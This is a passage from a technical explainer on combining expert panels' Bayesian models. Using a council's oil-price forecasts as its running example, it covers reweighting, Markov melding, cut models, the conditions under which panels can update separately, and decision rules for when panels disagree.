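The analyst gives each run a weight equal to the common probability of its oil price divided by the panel's own probability. High-price runs get 0.4 / 0.2 = 2, and low-price runs get 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The new forecast, in £ million, is

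(200 × 2 × 10 + 800 × 0.75 × 2) / 1,000 = 5.2

With only two oil prices, the analyst could have calculated this from the two averages. Reweighting is more useful when the oil price can take many values or the council wants the full distribution of losses, because the same weights apply to everything the model calculates in a run.

The new forecast is less precise, since it depends more heavily on the 200 high-price runs. A common rule of thumb for the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative is

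(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 1,000² / (200 × 2² + 800 × 0.75²) = 800

Losing the equivalent of 200 runs is worthwhile if new runs are slow. Taddy, Lee and Sansó (2008), in *Fast Bayesian Inference for Computer Simulation Inverse Problems*, describe a climate simulator and a groundwater model that already had plenty of simulated output, but for which exploring new settings could take a very long time. Reweighting can also be accurate. *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation in Bayesian Two-Step Procedures* (2025) tested a more elaborate version of it on datasets of 100 observations with missing values. On average, this version came closer than a neural network to the results of a full refit.

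### When a panel has to rerun its model

Reweighting works badly if the common distribution favours oil prices that a panel rarely simulated. In the previous section, the food-production panel's forecast was a bell curve with a mean of $70 and a standard deviation of $10, and the household-costs panel's had a mean of $90 and a standard deviation of $15. The table estimates the effective sample size of 1,000 runs from each panel after reweighting to each of three pools.

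| Common distribution | Food-production panel's runs | Household-costs panel's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool | 500 | 500 |
| Quantile averaging | 84 | 680 |
| Linear pool | No stable value | 590 |

The linear pool gives prices above $100 a probability of about 13%, but only one or two in 1,000 of the food-production panel's runs would have prices that high. Those runs would have to represent 13% of the distribution, so a single more extreme run could change the whole forecast. The panel should instead rerun its model with prices drawn from the common distribution, or at least add runs at high prices.

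A panel also has to rerun its model if it has no runs in part of the range, for instance because it always used one fixed oil price. Reweighting also doesn't match one panel's trials to the other's, so panels that need the shared list of oil prices described earlier have to rerun their models with those prices.

The analyst also has to know the panel's own distribution for the oil price to divide by it. If the panel's model calculates the price from other inputs, the analyst must estimate this distribution from the model's runs. These estimates are often too low at extreme prices, so dividing by them gives the runs at those prices far too much weight.

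Manderson and Goudie (2021), in *A numerically stable algorithm for integrating Bayesian models using Markov melding*, split a model of HIV among women at prenatal clinics into two parts. They rejoined the parts using a sampler that moves between candidate values for the shared quantity according to ratios of estimated probabilities. Many of the 24 runs got stuck near 0.02, a value that looked plausible only because of estimation error. They then divided the same number of samples, 3,000, among seven versions of the distribution, each shifted towards a different region. This gave accurate ratios in the tails, and the results closely matched a reference calculation.

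### From Bayesian melding to Markov melding

The idea of replacing an implied distribution comes from *Inference for deterministic simulation models* (Poole and Raftery, 2000). A deterministic model gives one output for each set of inputs, so a distribution for the inputs implies a distribution for the output. Experts may state a different distribution for the same output. An earlier method for combining the two could give different answers depending on how the analyst wrote the model's equations. The paper's solution, Bayesian melding, combines the implied and stated distributions with a logarithmic pool, then carries the result back to the inputs.

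Suppose the food-production panel's 0.2 probability of high oil prices comes from a model with three scenarios: a shipping disruption (0.15), a boom in world demand (0.05), and neither (0.80). Either event makes oil expensive. If the common probability of high prices is 0.4, the probability of a disruption rises to 0.30 and that of a boom to 0.10. Both double because the new probability of high prices contains no information about which event would cause them.

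*Bayesian uncertainty assessment in multicompartment deterministic simulation models for environmental risk assessment* (Bates, Cullen and Raftery, 2003) applied a special case of this method to environmental models. Goudie and colleagues then generalised it to several probabilistic models and any pool, and called it Markov melding. It applies marginal replacement to every panel's model and joins the altered models with a Markov combination. This keeps the panels' conditional distributions but changes their original tables. For the council, the result is the same network as before, with 0.4 as the probability of high oil prices. The household-costs panel's probability of steep bills falls from 0.70 to 0.60.

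The panels can keep their own software. In Goudie and colleagues' procedure, an analyst first draws samples from one model, then uses the sampled values of the shared variable as proposals in the other model, accepting or rejecting each one according to how well it fits there. To check the procedure against a known answer, Goudie's team split a model of British lapwings into one part for ringed birds and another for population counts. Rejoining the parts reproduced the original results in about 13.5 hours, compared with 22 hours for fitting the whole model at once.

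### The influenza models

No such answer was available for the influenza models described earlier. The shared quantity was the number of confirmed intensive-care admissions in England over 78 days in the winter of 2010–11, with separate figures for children and adults. The model of suspected cases used 11 weekly counts, laboratory tests, and typical stays of about 15 days for children and 9 for adults. Before the analysts added the counts, this model's distribution for the number of admissions was almost flat.

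The severity model's median estimates for the whole wave of infections were about 138 admissions of children and 2,230 of adults. The assumed share of these that fell within the 78 days averaged 60%, which implies roughly 83 admissions of children and 1,340 of adults in that period. These estimates are far more specific than the first model's flat distribution.

Goudie and colleagues joined the models using linear and logarithmic pools with several weights, and a product of experts. All of these gave noticeably less uncertain estimates than the weekly counts alone, especially for children. The choice of pool hardly mattered for adults because the counts contained much more information than any pooled distribution. For children, the weights in the logarithmic pool had some effect on the highest plausible number. An earlier team's approximation was close to melding with a product of experts.

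The result suggests that the choice of pool matters little, but only when there is plenty of data. For next year's oil price, the council has no data comparable to the weekly counts, so its common distribution will matter much more.

### Several shared variables

Panels can also form a chain. For example, the household-costs panel might share oil prices with the food-production panel and winter weather with a health panel. If the household-costs model links cold winters to expensive oil, the council would lose that link by replacing the two distributions separately. When high oil prices and a harsh winter each have a probability of 0.4, the probability of both is 0.16 if they are independent, but could be as high as 0.4 if they tend to occur together.

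In *Combining chains of Bayesian models with Markov melding*, Manderson and Goudie (2022) use one joint distribution for all the shared variables. Each panel keeps its conditional distribution given the shared variables it uses. If the middle panel in a chain treats its two shared variables as independent, the council can pool the distributions for each variable separately.

One of their examples involves patients in intensive care who may develop respiratory failure. One model estimates when the failure began, a second relates this time to the patient's risk factors, and a third tracks how some of those factors change. Staff measure the relevant oxygen ratio only a few times a day, so the starting time is uncertain. Analysts commonly pass on a single best estimate of such a quantity, which can make the next model's results look too certain. Manderson and Goudie's method also passes on the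 uncertainty.

Their sampler works poorly on long chains. *Chained Markov melding using divide and conquer sequential Monte Carlo* (Liu and Goudie, 2026) offers an alternative that builds the joint model in stages. It first draws thousands of samples from every other model in the chain, and different computers can do this in parallel. It then pairs samples from the models on either side of each skipped one and reweights the pairs according to the skipped model. This continues until the samples represent the whole chain.

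They tested the method 500 times on an artificial chain of 11 models. The table gives the average squared error for three of the shared quantities.

| Quantity shared by | First-stage samples | New method | New method with an improved final stage | Standard sampler for the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models 5 and 6 | 0.535 | 0.486 | 0.092 | 0.190 |
| Models 6 and 7 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
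| Models 8 and 9 | 2.689 | 2.633 | 2.574 | 1.194 |

The new method usually did about as well as the standard sampler, and the improved final stage helped greatly with the quantity shared by models 5 and 6. But the first-stage samples for models 8 and 9 were poor, and the later stages, which only reweight existing samples, could hardly improve them. The food-production panel has the same problem when it lacks runs at high oil prices.

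The method's main attraction is that no one has to run the whole model at once, which could help hospitals that aren't allowed to pool their patients' data. So far it handles only models linked in a chain. Liu and Goudie say that melding still needs extending to cases such as three models that share one quantity, two of which also share another. The UK food system has overlaps of this sort, so its panels would do better to keep a single owner for each variable.

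### Do the panel's conditional judgements survive?

Marginal replacement assumes that the food-production panel would still give expensive food a probability of 0.8 in a high-oil year after revising its view of how likely such a year is. That is reasonable if the panel based the figure on past high-oil years or on how much fuel and fertiliser farms use, but less so if it adjusted the figure to fit its old view of oil.

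Suppose food was expensive in 40% of past years, but the panel had no separate records for high-oil and low-oil years. It assumed that oil was high in 20% of years and that food was expensive in 30% of low-oil years, then set the figure for high-oil years at 80% to match the overall 40%. If oil was really high in 40% of years, the figure for high-oil years that fits the records is 55%. The panel's 80% was too high because its 20% was too low, and correcting only the 20% produces a forecast of 50%, which doesn't match the recorded 40%.

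What the panel should conclude about food prices also depends on why the oil probability changed. In the three-scenario model, suppose expensive food has a probability of 0.9 after a shipping disruption and 0.5 after a demand boom. A disruption is three times as likely as a boom, so the average for high-oil years is 0.8. The table compares marginal replacement with what the panel should conclude if only one of the two events has become more likely.

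| Why high oil prices became more likely | Probability of dear food if oil is high | Overall probability of dear food |
|---|---|---|
| Both events, in the old proportion | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Disruption only | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Demand boom only | 0.65 | 0.44 |

If the council knows the reason, it should use the scenario instead of the oil price as the shared variable. The panels can then keep their judgements about each scenario, which are more likely to remain valid after the change.

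Expectations can also affect the consequences of a high price. Farmers who expect one may buy fertiliser early, so a price that everyone expected could do less damage than the same price arriving as a surprise.

An analyst can test the assumption by asking the panel where its conditional figures came from, and whether it would still give the same figures if it believed the common distribution. The panel should also see the new overall forecast of 0.50 before the council uses it. If the panel can't defend that forecast, it should revise its conditional judgements, even though the revised model will be further from the original in Kullback-Leibler divergence.

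Goudie and colleagues suggest a different adjustment if the panels agree about the quantity but measure it on different scales, and nobody knows how to convert between them. The analyst matches quantiles, so a panel's median corresponds to the common median. The food-production panel's results for $70 oil might then become its results for $80 oil. This would be a mistake if the panels disagreed about the price itself, because it would attach the consequences of $70 oil to $80 oil.

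### Strong conflict

Goudie and colleagues advise against melding models whose distributions for the shared variable conflict substantially. Suppose one panel expects oil to cost $70 and the other expects $130, each with a standard deviation of $10. A logarithmic pool with equal weights is centred on $100 and puts a 68% probability on prices between $90 and $110, a range to which each panel gives only about 2%. The joint model would then depend mostly on prices that neither panel expected and whose consequences both may have considered least carefully.

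The council should first check that the panels mean the same quantity. If they do, it should look for an error or bias in one of the sources before combining anything. Analysts can sometimes include such a bias in the model, for example by estimating how much a source tends to overstate prices.

### Cut models

Even after the panels adopt a common distribution, a weak model can change it. Suppose the household-costs panel sees a surge in orders for heating oil, and in its model such a surge is three times as likely before a high-price year as before other years. In a fully joined model, this raises the probability of high oil prices from 0.40 to 0.67, and the probability of high food prices from 0.50 to 0.63. If a new boiler subsidy that the model leaves out caused the surge, the household-costs panel's mistake has distorted the food forecast. *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative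 models* (2023) makes the general point that a fault in either of two joined modules contaminates the conclusions of both.

A cut model prevents this by blocking information in one direction. Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017), in *Better together?*, describe the difference. Let D₁ be the data of the panel that owns the oil price and D₂ the household-costs panel's data. The joint distribution of the oil price x and heating bills z is then

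full model: P(x given D₁ and D₂) × P(z given x and D₂)

cut model: P(x given D₁) × P(z given x and D₂)

In the cut model, the probability of high oil prices stays at 0.40. The household-costs panel still uses its data to learn about bills at each oil price. *Optimization-centric cutting feedback for semiparametric models* (2025) notes that uncertainty about the shared quantity still affects the panel's forecasts.

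The cut is a form of marginal replacement, since it changes the distribution of x in the full model and keeps the conditional distribution of z. It also has a similar justification. *A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference* (Liu and Goudie, 2022) proves that, among the distributions that block the feedback, the cut distribution is the closest to the full one in Kullback-Leibler divergence. The paper also extends the method to more than two modules, though someone still has to decide which modules to trust.

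In drug research, that question often has a clear answer. Jacob and colleagues explain that scientists generally understand what the body does to a drug better than what the drug does to the body. Some therefore estimate drug concentrations first and don't let the less reliable model of the drug's effects alter those estimates. The paper gives four examples in which such a cut works better than the full model, but they don't show how often a cut helps.

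A cut can also discard good evidence. If the surge in orders did signal high oil prices, the council would be wrong to stay at 0.40. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) describes a compromise called semi-modular inference, which uses only part of the information from the suspect module. The analyst could raise the council's factor of three to a power between 0 (a complete cut) and 1 (the full model). A power of one half gives high oil prices a probability of 0.54.

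Jacob and colleagues propose choosing between full and cut models by how well they predict data, measured with the logarithmic score. Annual oil prices again give the council too few results for this. Giving oil a single owner already creates a cut unless the other panels send the owner their evidence. If the household-costs panel reports the surge in orders, the energy panel can find out about the boiler subsidy before deciding whether to change its 0.4.

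## Staying coherent as panels learn separately

Suppose both of the council's panels have put the common probability of 0.4 into their models. Each then resumes studying its own data, and they soon disagree about oil again.

How far they move depends on how much evidence the 0.4 represents. Let θ be the share of years in which oil prices are high, under conditions like next year's. A Beta distribution conveniently describes uncertainty about θ. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a / (a + b), and after h high-price cases and l low-price ones it becomes Beta(a + h, b + l). Both panels start with Beta(4, 6), which has a mean of 0.4 and counts for about as much as ten cases.

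The household-costs panel examines ten past cases and finds high prices in eight, so its distribution becomes Beta(12, 8), with a mean of 0.60. The food-production panel examines ten other cases and finds high prices in one, so its distribution becomes Beta(5, 15), with a mean of 0.25. Each panel has updated correctly on the cases it examined. But the subsidised fuel scheme, which costs £1 million at any oil price, now appears to save £2.15 million, because 1 + 9 × (0.25 − 0.60) = −2.15.

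### Putting separate evidence back together

Someone who had seen all 20 cases would have counted nine high prices and 11 low ones, which gives Beta(13, 17), with a mean of about 0.43. The council can reach the same answer without seeing the cases. Each panel's new distribution (its posterior) is proportional to the shared prior multiplied by the likelihood, which is the probability of that panel's data at each value of θ. Multiplying the two posteriors therefore counts each likelihood once and the prior twice. Dividing once by the prior corrects this:

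Beta(12, 8) × Beta(5, 15) / Beta(4, 6) is proportional to Beta(13, 17)

The numbers combine as 12 + 5 − 4 = 13 and 8 + 15 − 6 = 17. In *Bayesian Group Belief*, Dietrich (2008) derives the general rule for n people, which is to multiply their posteriors and divide by the shared prior n − 1 times. Nobody has to describe their evidence, which may be too complex or personal to put into words.

The table compares this rule with two averages that give the panels equal weight. The last column shows what happens if the council then updates the combined distribution on ten further cases, all with low prices.

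| Method | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean after ten low-price cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prior alone | 0.400 | 0.15 | 0.200 |
| Multiply, then divide by the prior | 0.433 | 0.09 | 0.325 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.425 | 0.11 | 0.283 |
| Linear pool | 0.425 | 0.20 | 0.169 |

The averages have nearly the right mean, but they misstate how much the panels have learned. The logarithmic pool is equivalent to counting every case at half weight. The linear pool leaves the council less certain than it was before either panel looked at any data. These errors matter once more evidence arrives. The hardship fund is worthwhile above 0.3, so the council would rightly keep it after the ten low-price cases but would drop it if it had used either average. The logarithmic pool's external Bayesianity doesn't help, because it covers only evidence that every panel sees.

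The panels must hand over their whole distributions for θ. Suppose each panel had found high prices in eight of its own ten cases. All the evidence together would give Beta(20, 10), a probability of 0.67 that next year's price is high. If the council instead applied Dietrich's rule to the panels' two reports of 0.60, it would get odds of 1.5 × 1.5 / 0.667 = 3.375, or a probability of 0.77. The rule requires the panels' evidence to be independent given the event they are judging. Their cases are independent given θ, but they are still connected through θ if all we know is whether next year's price is high.

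Independence also means that no case appears in both panels' records. Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, give the example of one person who has seen 30 heads in 100 coin tosses and another who has seen 3 in 10. Together they have seen 33 heads in 110 tosses only if they watched different tosses. If they watched some of the same ones, they have to find out what the overlap was and subtract it.

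The council should also ask whether the two sets of cases belong together. If twenty cases, nine of them high-price, were divided at random into two groups of ten, the high-price cases would split at least as unevenly as eight and one only about once in 180 times. Perhaps one panel drew its cases from a decade of wars and the other from a decade of gluts. If so, no single θ describes both sets, and Beta(13, 17) is far too narrow.

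### When each panel can safely learn alone

This problem shouldn't arise if only one panel is responsible for the oil price. An energy panel keeps θ, the food-production panel keeps the probabilities of expensive food at each oil price, and the household-costs panel keeps those of high bills. Smith and colleagues worked out when panels with separate parameters like these can update them without consulting each other.

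Ideally, the system is both distributed and sound. It is distributed if the supra-Bayesian's beliefs depend only on what each panel works out on its own. It is sound if it is adequate and the supra-Bayesian can adopt all the panels' beliefs without contradiction. Both properties depend on panel independence, which means that, given all the evidence in the system, learning one panel's parameters would not change anyone's beliefs about another's.

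Write θᵢ for panel i's parameters and θ₋ᵢ for everyone else's. Let C be the evidence that all the panels share, Eᵢ the evidence that panel i uses for its own parameters, E all the panels' evidence of this kind, and A everything the system has admitted. The symbol ⊥ means "is irrelevant to". Smith and colleagues' four conditions, which must hold under every policy, are then:

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
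|---|---|---|
| Delegable | A ⊥ θ, given C and E | Nothing in the system matters beyond the shared evidence and what each panel knows about its own subject |
| Separately informed | Eᵢ ⊥ θ₋ᵢ, given C and θᵢ | A panel's own evidence bears on other panels' parameters only through its own |
| Cutting | E ⊥ θᵢ, given C, Eᵢ and θ₋ᵢ | No other panel has used evidence that panel i would also want |
| Commonly separated | All the θᵢ are independent, given C | The shared evidence doesn't link the panels' parameters |

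Each condition can fail in an ordinary way. The system isn't delegable if the household-costs panel keeps a useful shipping report to itself. A hidden common cause can stop the panels from being separately informed. The cutting condition fails if a panel averages over another panel's parameter to use some data, because the supra-Bayesian then learns about both panels' parameters from those data. The last condition fails in the earlier example, where Gulf exports affected both the energy panel's and the food-production panel's figures.

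Smith and colleagues' first theorem is that an adequate system that meets all four conditions is sound and distributed. In the proof, the panels' parameters start out independent given the shared evidence. Panel i's own evidence bears only on θᵢ, so it doesn't make the parameters dependent. The other panels' evidence adds no information about θᵢ, and the system contains no other relevant evidence. Panel i would therefore reach the same conclusion about θᵢ if it saw all the evidence.

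This argument uses only general rules about irrelevance, so it also covers systems that don't use probabilities. It also holds for any utility function. Leonelli and colleagues showed in their work on group decisions that weaker conditions are enough if the system only has to compute expected utilities. For example, to score a policy by the product of two panels' parameters, the system only needs the average of the product to equal the product of the averages, which is a weaker condition than full independence.

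### Which new data preserve this

The second theorem concerns data that arrive later. Suppose the system meets the four conditions at the start, and the likelihood of all the data x that it admits splits into one factor per panel:

L(θ given x) = L₁(θ₁ given t₁(x)) × L₂(θ₂ given t₂(x)) × …

Here tᵢ(x) is a summary of the data that panel i knows. The system then stays sound and distributed, because the prior is already a product of the panels' separate distributions, and multiplying it by a likelihood of this form gives another such product. The theorem assumes that the prior has a density, as a Beta distribution does. Leonelli, Barons and Smith (2018), in *A conditional independence framework for coherent modularized inference*, state the result as "if and only if", so when the likelihood doesn't split, the panels' parameters become linked and separate updating is no longer sound.

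Complete records pass this test in the council's network. A year with high oil prices, dear food and steep bills has probability

θ × P(dear food given high oil) × P(steep bills given high oil)

and each panel owns one factor. If the record omits the oil price, the probability of a year with dear food is

θ × P(dear food given high oil) + (1 − θ) × P(dear food given low oil)

This sum combines the energy panel's parameter with the food-production panel's. Several years of high food prices might mean that oil was often expensive or that food is expensive regardless of the oil price, and neither panel can determine which on its own.

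An experiment can also pass the test, even when it informs two panels, as long as its design keeps their parameters separate. In a nuclear emergency example from Leonelli's *Bayesian Decision Support in Complex Modular Systems* (2015), a panel exposes food plants to measured doses of radiation in a laboratory and records how much they absorb. Because the experimenters set the dose, the results carry no information about how radiation spreads, which is another panel's subject. But the panel has to assume that plants in a contaminated field would absorb the same amount from the same exposure.

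Keeping panels separate takes more care when forecasts run over many months or years. Smith and colleagues report that general dynamic Bayesian networks, a common way to model several linked series over time, lack the properties needed to do this. They recommend multiregression dynamic models, in which each series depends on its own parameters and on the current values of the series that feed it. For example, this month's food distribution would depend on this month's production. The panels' parameters then stay independent of each other at every step, given the past.

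### Counting only the joint event

Smith and colleagues illustrate the danger with the two panels on food safety. Let θ₁ be the probability that a foodstuff is poisonous and θ₂ the probability that quality controls fail to catch it. (They define the second event as the controls working, but the public is exposed only if the controls fail.) The panels treat the two events as independent once these probabilities are known, so the probability of exposure is θ₁ × θ₂.

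Suppose the only data are that five of 100 sampled foodstuffs poisoned someone. The likelihood is proportional to

(θ₁θ₂)⁵ × (1 − θ₁θ₂)⁹⁵

The second part can't be split into a factor for each panel. The data indicate that the product is about 0.05, so if θ₁ is large then θ₂ must be small, and vice versa.

To see what follows, suppose each parameter was equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, independently of the other. After the data, the probabilities of the four combinations are:

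| | θ₂ = 0.1 | θ₂ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| θ₁ = 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.496 |
| θ₁ = 0.5 | 0.496 | less than 0.001 |

The correct probability of exposure is 0.050. But each panel, looking only at its own parameter, calculates a mean of 0.298, and a system that multiplies the two means gets 0.089.

The error grows when one panel learns more. Suppose the first panel's inspections establish that θ₁ is 0.5. The table shows that θ₂ is then almost certainly 0.1, so the probability of exposure is still 0.05. If the second panel doesn't hear about the inspections, it keeps its mean of 0.298, and the system reports 0.149, about three times the correct value.

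### An example that fails for a different reason

Just before this case, Smith and colleagues give another, in which inspectors record both events for each of 100 foodstuffs.

| | Controls work | Controls fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe food | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Poisonous food | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If each panel starts with a prior centred on 0.5 and sees only its own totals, both means stay at 0.5 and the system puts the probability of exposure at 0.25. Smith and colleagues contrast this with the probability of about 0.05 given by a supra-Bayesian who also starts with θ₁ and θ₂ independent but sees the whole table. They present the difference as a danger of separate updating.

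But the example also assumes that the two events are unrelated once θ₁ and θ₂ are known. Under that assumption, the likelihood of the whole table is proportional to

θ₁⁵⁰(1 − θ₁)⁵⁰ × θ₂⁵⁰(1 − θ₂)⁵⁰

This has one factor per panel and depends only on the totals. The supra-Bayesian would therefore also get 0.25, and by the second theorem separate updating is sound here.

The figure of 0.05 requires a different model, in which the controls' failure rate depends on whether the food is poisonous. The second panel then estimates two failure rates, one for safe food and one for poisonous food. With uniform priors, its estimate for poisonous food is 6/52, so the probability of exposure is 0.5 × 6/52 = 0.058. The likelihood still splits by panel, so the panels can work separately as long as the second one sees the whole table.

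The real fault is therefore a missing arrow in the network. If the events were unrelated, each cell of the table would contain about 25 foodstuffs. Leonelli notes in his version of the example that the data appear to conflict with the independence assumption, and that dropping it gives a simple solution.

Neither panel could have found the fault from its own totals, because they look normal. Someone has to check the agreed structure against joint data, even when every panel's own model performs well. Smith and colleagues suggest comparing the system's forecasts with what happens after the centre adopts a policy. They think this is feasible for a food-policy system but very difficult during a nuclear emergency.

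### Why overlapping panels are especially exposed

If the food-production panel is responsible for {oil, food} and the household-costs panel for {oil, bills}, θ belongs to both. The panels' parameters can't vary independently, because θ must have the same value in both models. Panel independence therefore fails before any data arrive. Giving both panels the same prior makes the system coherent at first, but Smith and colleagues warn that nothing keeps the panels in agreement once they update on different data. This is how the council's panels went from a shared 0.4 to 0.60 and 0.25.

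Making one panel responsible for oil removes the duplicate parameter, but the other panel still needs to pass on its data. If the food-production panel owned θ and never received the household-costs panel's ten cases, every module would use 0.25, even though the combined evidence supports 0.43.

Panels that can't agree on an owner could instead recombine their distributions at fixed dates with Dietrich's rule. Each would then put the result, Beta(13, 17), back into its model. At the next date they would have to divide by Beta(13, 17), since that is now their shared starting point. Dividing by the old Beta(4, 6) would count the first 20 cases twice. Between dates the system would be incoherent, so the council should compare policies only right after the panels recombine their distributions.

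### Rules for admitting evidence

Smith and colleagues want the panels to agree on a rule, which they call an admissibility protocol, for what evidence may enter the system. They base the idea on Cochrane reviews in medicine, which select studies of treatments by fixed quality standards. An integrating system needs such standards too, but its rule must also exclude data that would link the panels' parameters, even if the data come from a well-run study.

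Leonelli describes a simple version in which the panels list the independent data sources they all recognise, and admit complete data sets from every source whose likelihood splits by panel. He proves that this is the largest collection they can admit from those sources while keeping the system sound and distributed.

The rule would exclude the count of five poisonings in 100, although that count measures what the public cares about. In the example with two possible values for each parameter, excluding the count keeps the probability of exposure at 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, when the evidence supports 0.05. In a poorly studied field, such incomplete records may be the only ones available, and Leonelli acknowledges that they can be essential.

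Excluded evidence can still serve as a check. A system that gives exposure a probability of 0.09 predicts about nine poisonings in 100, and the count of five suggests this is too high. The council could then ask the panels to review their figures, or commission a study that records both events for each foodstuff.

### When the conditions fail

The most accurate remedy is for the affected panels to share their data and update together. In the poisoning example, the two panels would jointly maintain the table of four combinations and use any news about θ₁ to update θ₂ as well. They would give up some independence, and neither could defend its figures to an auditor without the other. That seems reasonable for two panels, but if most panels had to do this, the system would be close to the single giant model that its designers wanted to avoid.

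Otherwise, Smith and colleagues, like Leonelli, Barons and Smith, propose approximations similar to variational Bayes, which replaces a complicated joint distribution with a simpler one that is as close to it as possible. If the simpler one is a product of separate distributions, the panels can go back to working alone. Smith and colleagues say preliminary results are encouraging, provided that someone keeps checking whether the agreed structure still fits the data.

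The poisoning example shows why the checks matter. The usual version of the technique uses the product distribution q with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence D(q, p) from the true distribution p. Here, that q puts about 98% probability on θ₁ = 0.5 and almost 100% on θ₂ = 0.1. The resulting probability of exposure, 0.049, is almost exactly right, but swapping the two values gives an equally close distribution, and the data gave no reason to prefer either one. If inspections later show that θ₁ is 0.1, the system will multiply 0.1 by 0.1 and report a probability of 0.01. The correct figure is still about 0.05, and the original count of five poisonings in 100 would reveal the mistake if the council had kept it.

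## Leaving the disagreement open

The council can use the integrating system without first merging the panels' oil forecasts. It can run the model once with the food-production panel's probability of 0.2 in every module, run it again with the household-costs panel's 0.6, and compare how the two runs rank the policies. Each run is coherent because it uses only one distribution for the oil price.

In the earlier table of council spending, the hardship fund in effect costs £3 million and, if oil prices are high, saves £10 million. Its expected net benefit is therefore £(10q − 3) million, where q is the probability of high oil prices. The fund has an expected loss of £1 million in the run with q = 0.2 and an expected gain of £3 million in the run with q = 0.6. With the average, q = 0.4, the expected gain is £1 million.

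The runs differ on whether the fund comes out ahead because the threshold of 0.3 lies between the panels' probabilities. If the panels had said 0.4 and 0.6, the fund would have come out ahead in both runs, and the council could have set it up without deciding which panel was right.

### Whole runs and mixed runs

Running the whole model twice differs from letting each module keep its own panel's distribution within a single run. The subsidised fuel scheme, which costs £1 million at any oil price, shows the difference. The table gives its expected cost in £ million for each combination of the two probabilities.

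| | Household module uses 0.2 | Household module uses 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Food module uses 0.2 | 1.0 | −2.6 |
| Food module uses 0.6 | 4.6 | 1.0 |

Both whole runs give the correct cost, but the mixed runs don't, and one of them shows a saving when the scheme is certain to lose money. An analyst who listed each module's alternatives separately and ran every combination would include the mixed runs. With equal weights, the four results would still average £1 million, but the cost would appear very uncertain when it is actually fixed.

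### What it is worth to find out who is right

Keeping the runs separate lets the council calculate how much it should pay to settle the disagreement. Suppose it thinks each panel is equally likely to be right. As with the shipping reports earlier, it would set up the fund only if it learned that the probability was 0.6. Its expected gain would be 0.5 × £3 million = £1.5 million, compared with £1 million if it decides now, so learning which panel is right is worth £0.5 million.

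Learning next year's oil price itself would be worth more. The council would then set up the fund only in a high-price year, for an expected gain of 0.4 × 7 = £2.8 million. That is £1.8 million more than it can expect now, so no research on the oil price could be worth more than that for this decision.

If both panels had reported 0.4, the fund would still have an expected benefit of £1 million and knowing the price would still be worth £1.8 million, but finding out which panel was right would be worth nothing. A council that keeps only the pooled 0.4 can't distinguish this case from the one where the panels disagree, so it can't tell whether to delay its decision for evidence that might show which panel is right.

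### The case against combining, and the reply

Panels may disagree because they have different theories. One might expect Gulf oil exports to recover while the other expects them to stay low. Morgan, in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), is wary of combining experts' judgements in such cases, because an average can hide both the rival theories and a disagreement that matters to the decision. The average of the earlier $70 and $130 forecasts, for example, is $100, a price neither panel expects.

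In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, Keith (1996) adds that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. The council would make this mistake if it weighted the panels equally by counting each as a vote. Two more panels that relied on the household-costs panel's theory would raise the average from 0.4 to 0.5 without adding any evidence.

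These are good reasons to look at the separate runs, but the council still has to choose. Doing nothing is also a choice, since it means going without the fund. And whichever policy the council picks, it has in some way weighed the runs against each other. With two policies, it's easy to see how. If w is the weight on the household-costs panel, the fund is better when

0.2 × (1 − w) + 0.6 × w > 0.3

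which means when w is above 0.25. The council's members don't have to agree on an exact weight. They only have to agree whether the household-costs panel deserves at least a quarter of their confidence, which is probably an easier question.

Morgan also warns that eliciting experts' judgements is not a cheap substitute for research, so the council should first ask whether a study costing less than £0.5 million could show which panel is right.

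### Choosing with several distributions

Decision theorists have proposed rules for choosing without fixed weights. To compare them, suppose the council could also set up a smaller fund. Regret, in the last column, is a policy's expected cost minus the lowest expected cost in the same run.

| Policy (£ million) | Cost if oil is low | Cost if oil is high | Expected cost at 0.2 | Expected cost at 0.6 | Largest regret |
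|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fund | 7 | 27 | 11 | 19 | 3 |
| Full fund | 10 | 20 | 12 | 16 | 1 |
| Smaller fund | 8.6 | 21.6 | 11.2 | 16.4 | 0.4 |

Under the worst-case rule, the council compares each policy's highest expected cost and picks the full fund, at £16 million. This protects the council if the household-costs panel is right. But every policy costs more when oil is expensive, so the food-production panel's estimate has no effect on the choice. A third panel could determine the choice by reporting 0.9, even if its evidence were weak.

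The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed keeping every policy that is best under at least one distribution in the set. If the set contains only 0.2 and 0.6, the council keeps "no fund" and "full fund" and drops the smaller fund, although the smaller fund is never far from the best. But Levi also required the set to include every weighted average of its members, which brings back the smaller fund because it is the cheapest policy when the probability is between about 0.23 and 0.47. The council then needs another rule to choose among all three policies. Levi suggested comparing their worst outcomes, which would again favour the full fund.

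Robust decision making is a more practical approach. Analysts test policies under many combinations of assumptions, look for one that does tolerably well in most of them, and study the conditions in which it fails. They often measure performance by regret, which favours the smaller fund here. They also look for policies that can change as evidence arrives. The council, for example, could start with the smaller fund and enlarge it if Gulf exports haven't recovered by spring. Robert Lempert, Michael Schlesinger and Steven Bankes wrote about such adaptive strategies for climate policy in the same 1996 journal issue as Keith's essay.

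Robust decision making still requires judgement, because the results depend on which runs the analysts include. A policy's regret can also change when someone adds another policy to the list. But the smaller fund is a strong candidate here. It is the best policy for any weight on the household-costs panel between about 7% and 67%, so members with very different opinions of the panels could all support it.

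Leaving the disagreement open can lead the council to pass up a sure gain. Suppose it considers the full fund and, separately, a supply deal that gains £4 million if oil is low and loses £5 million if oil is high. Levi's rule allows it to reject both the fund, which has an expected loss if the probability of high oil is 0.2, and the deal, which has an expected loss if that probability is 0.6. But together they gain £1 million if oil is low and £2 million if it is high. The philosopher Adam Elga used a similar pair of bets to argue for precise probabilities. A council with a single probability would never reject both, since it would reject the fund only below 0.3 and the deal only above about 0.44. Supporters of using sets of probabilities can reply that the council should consider the two proposals together, though in practice proposals often reach a council months apart.

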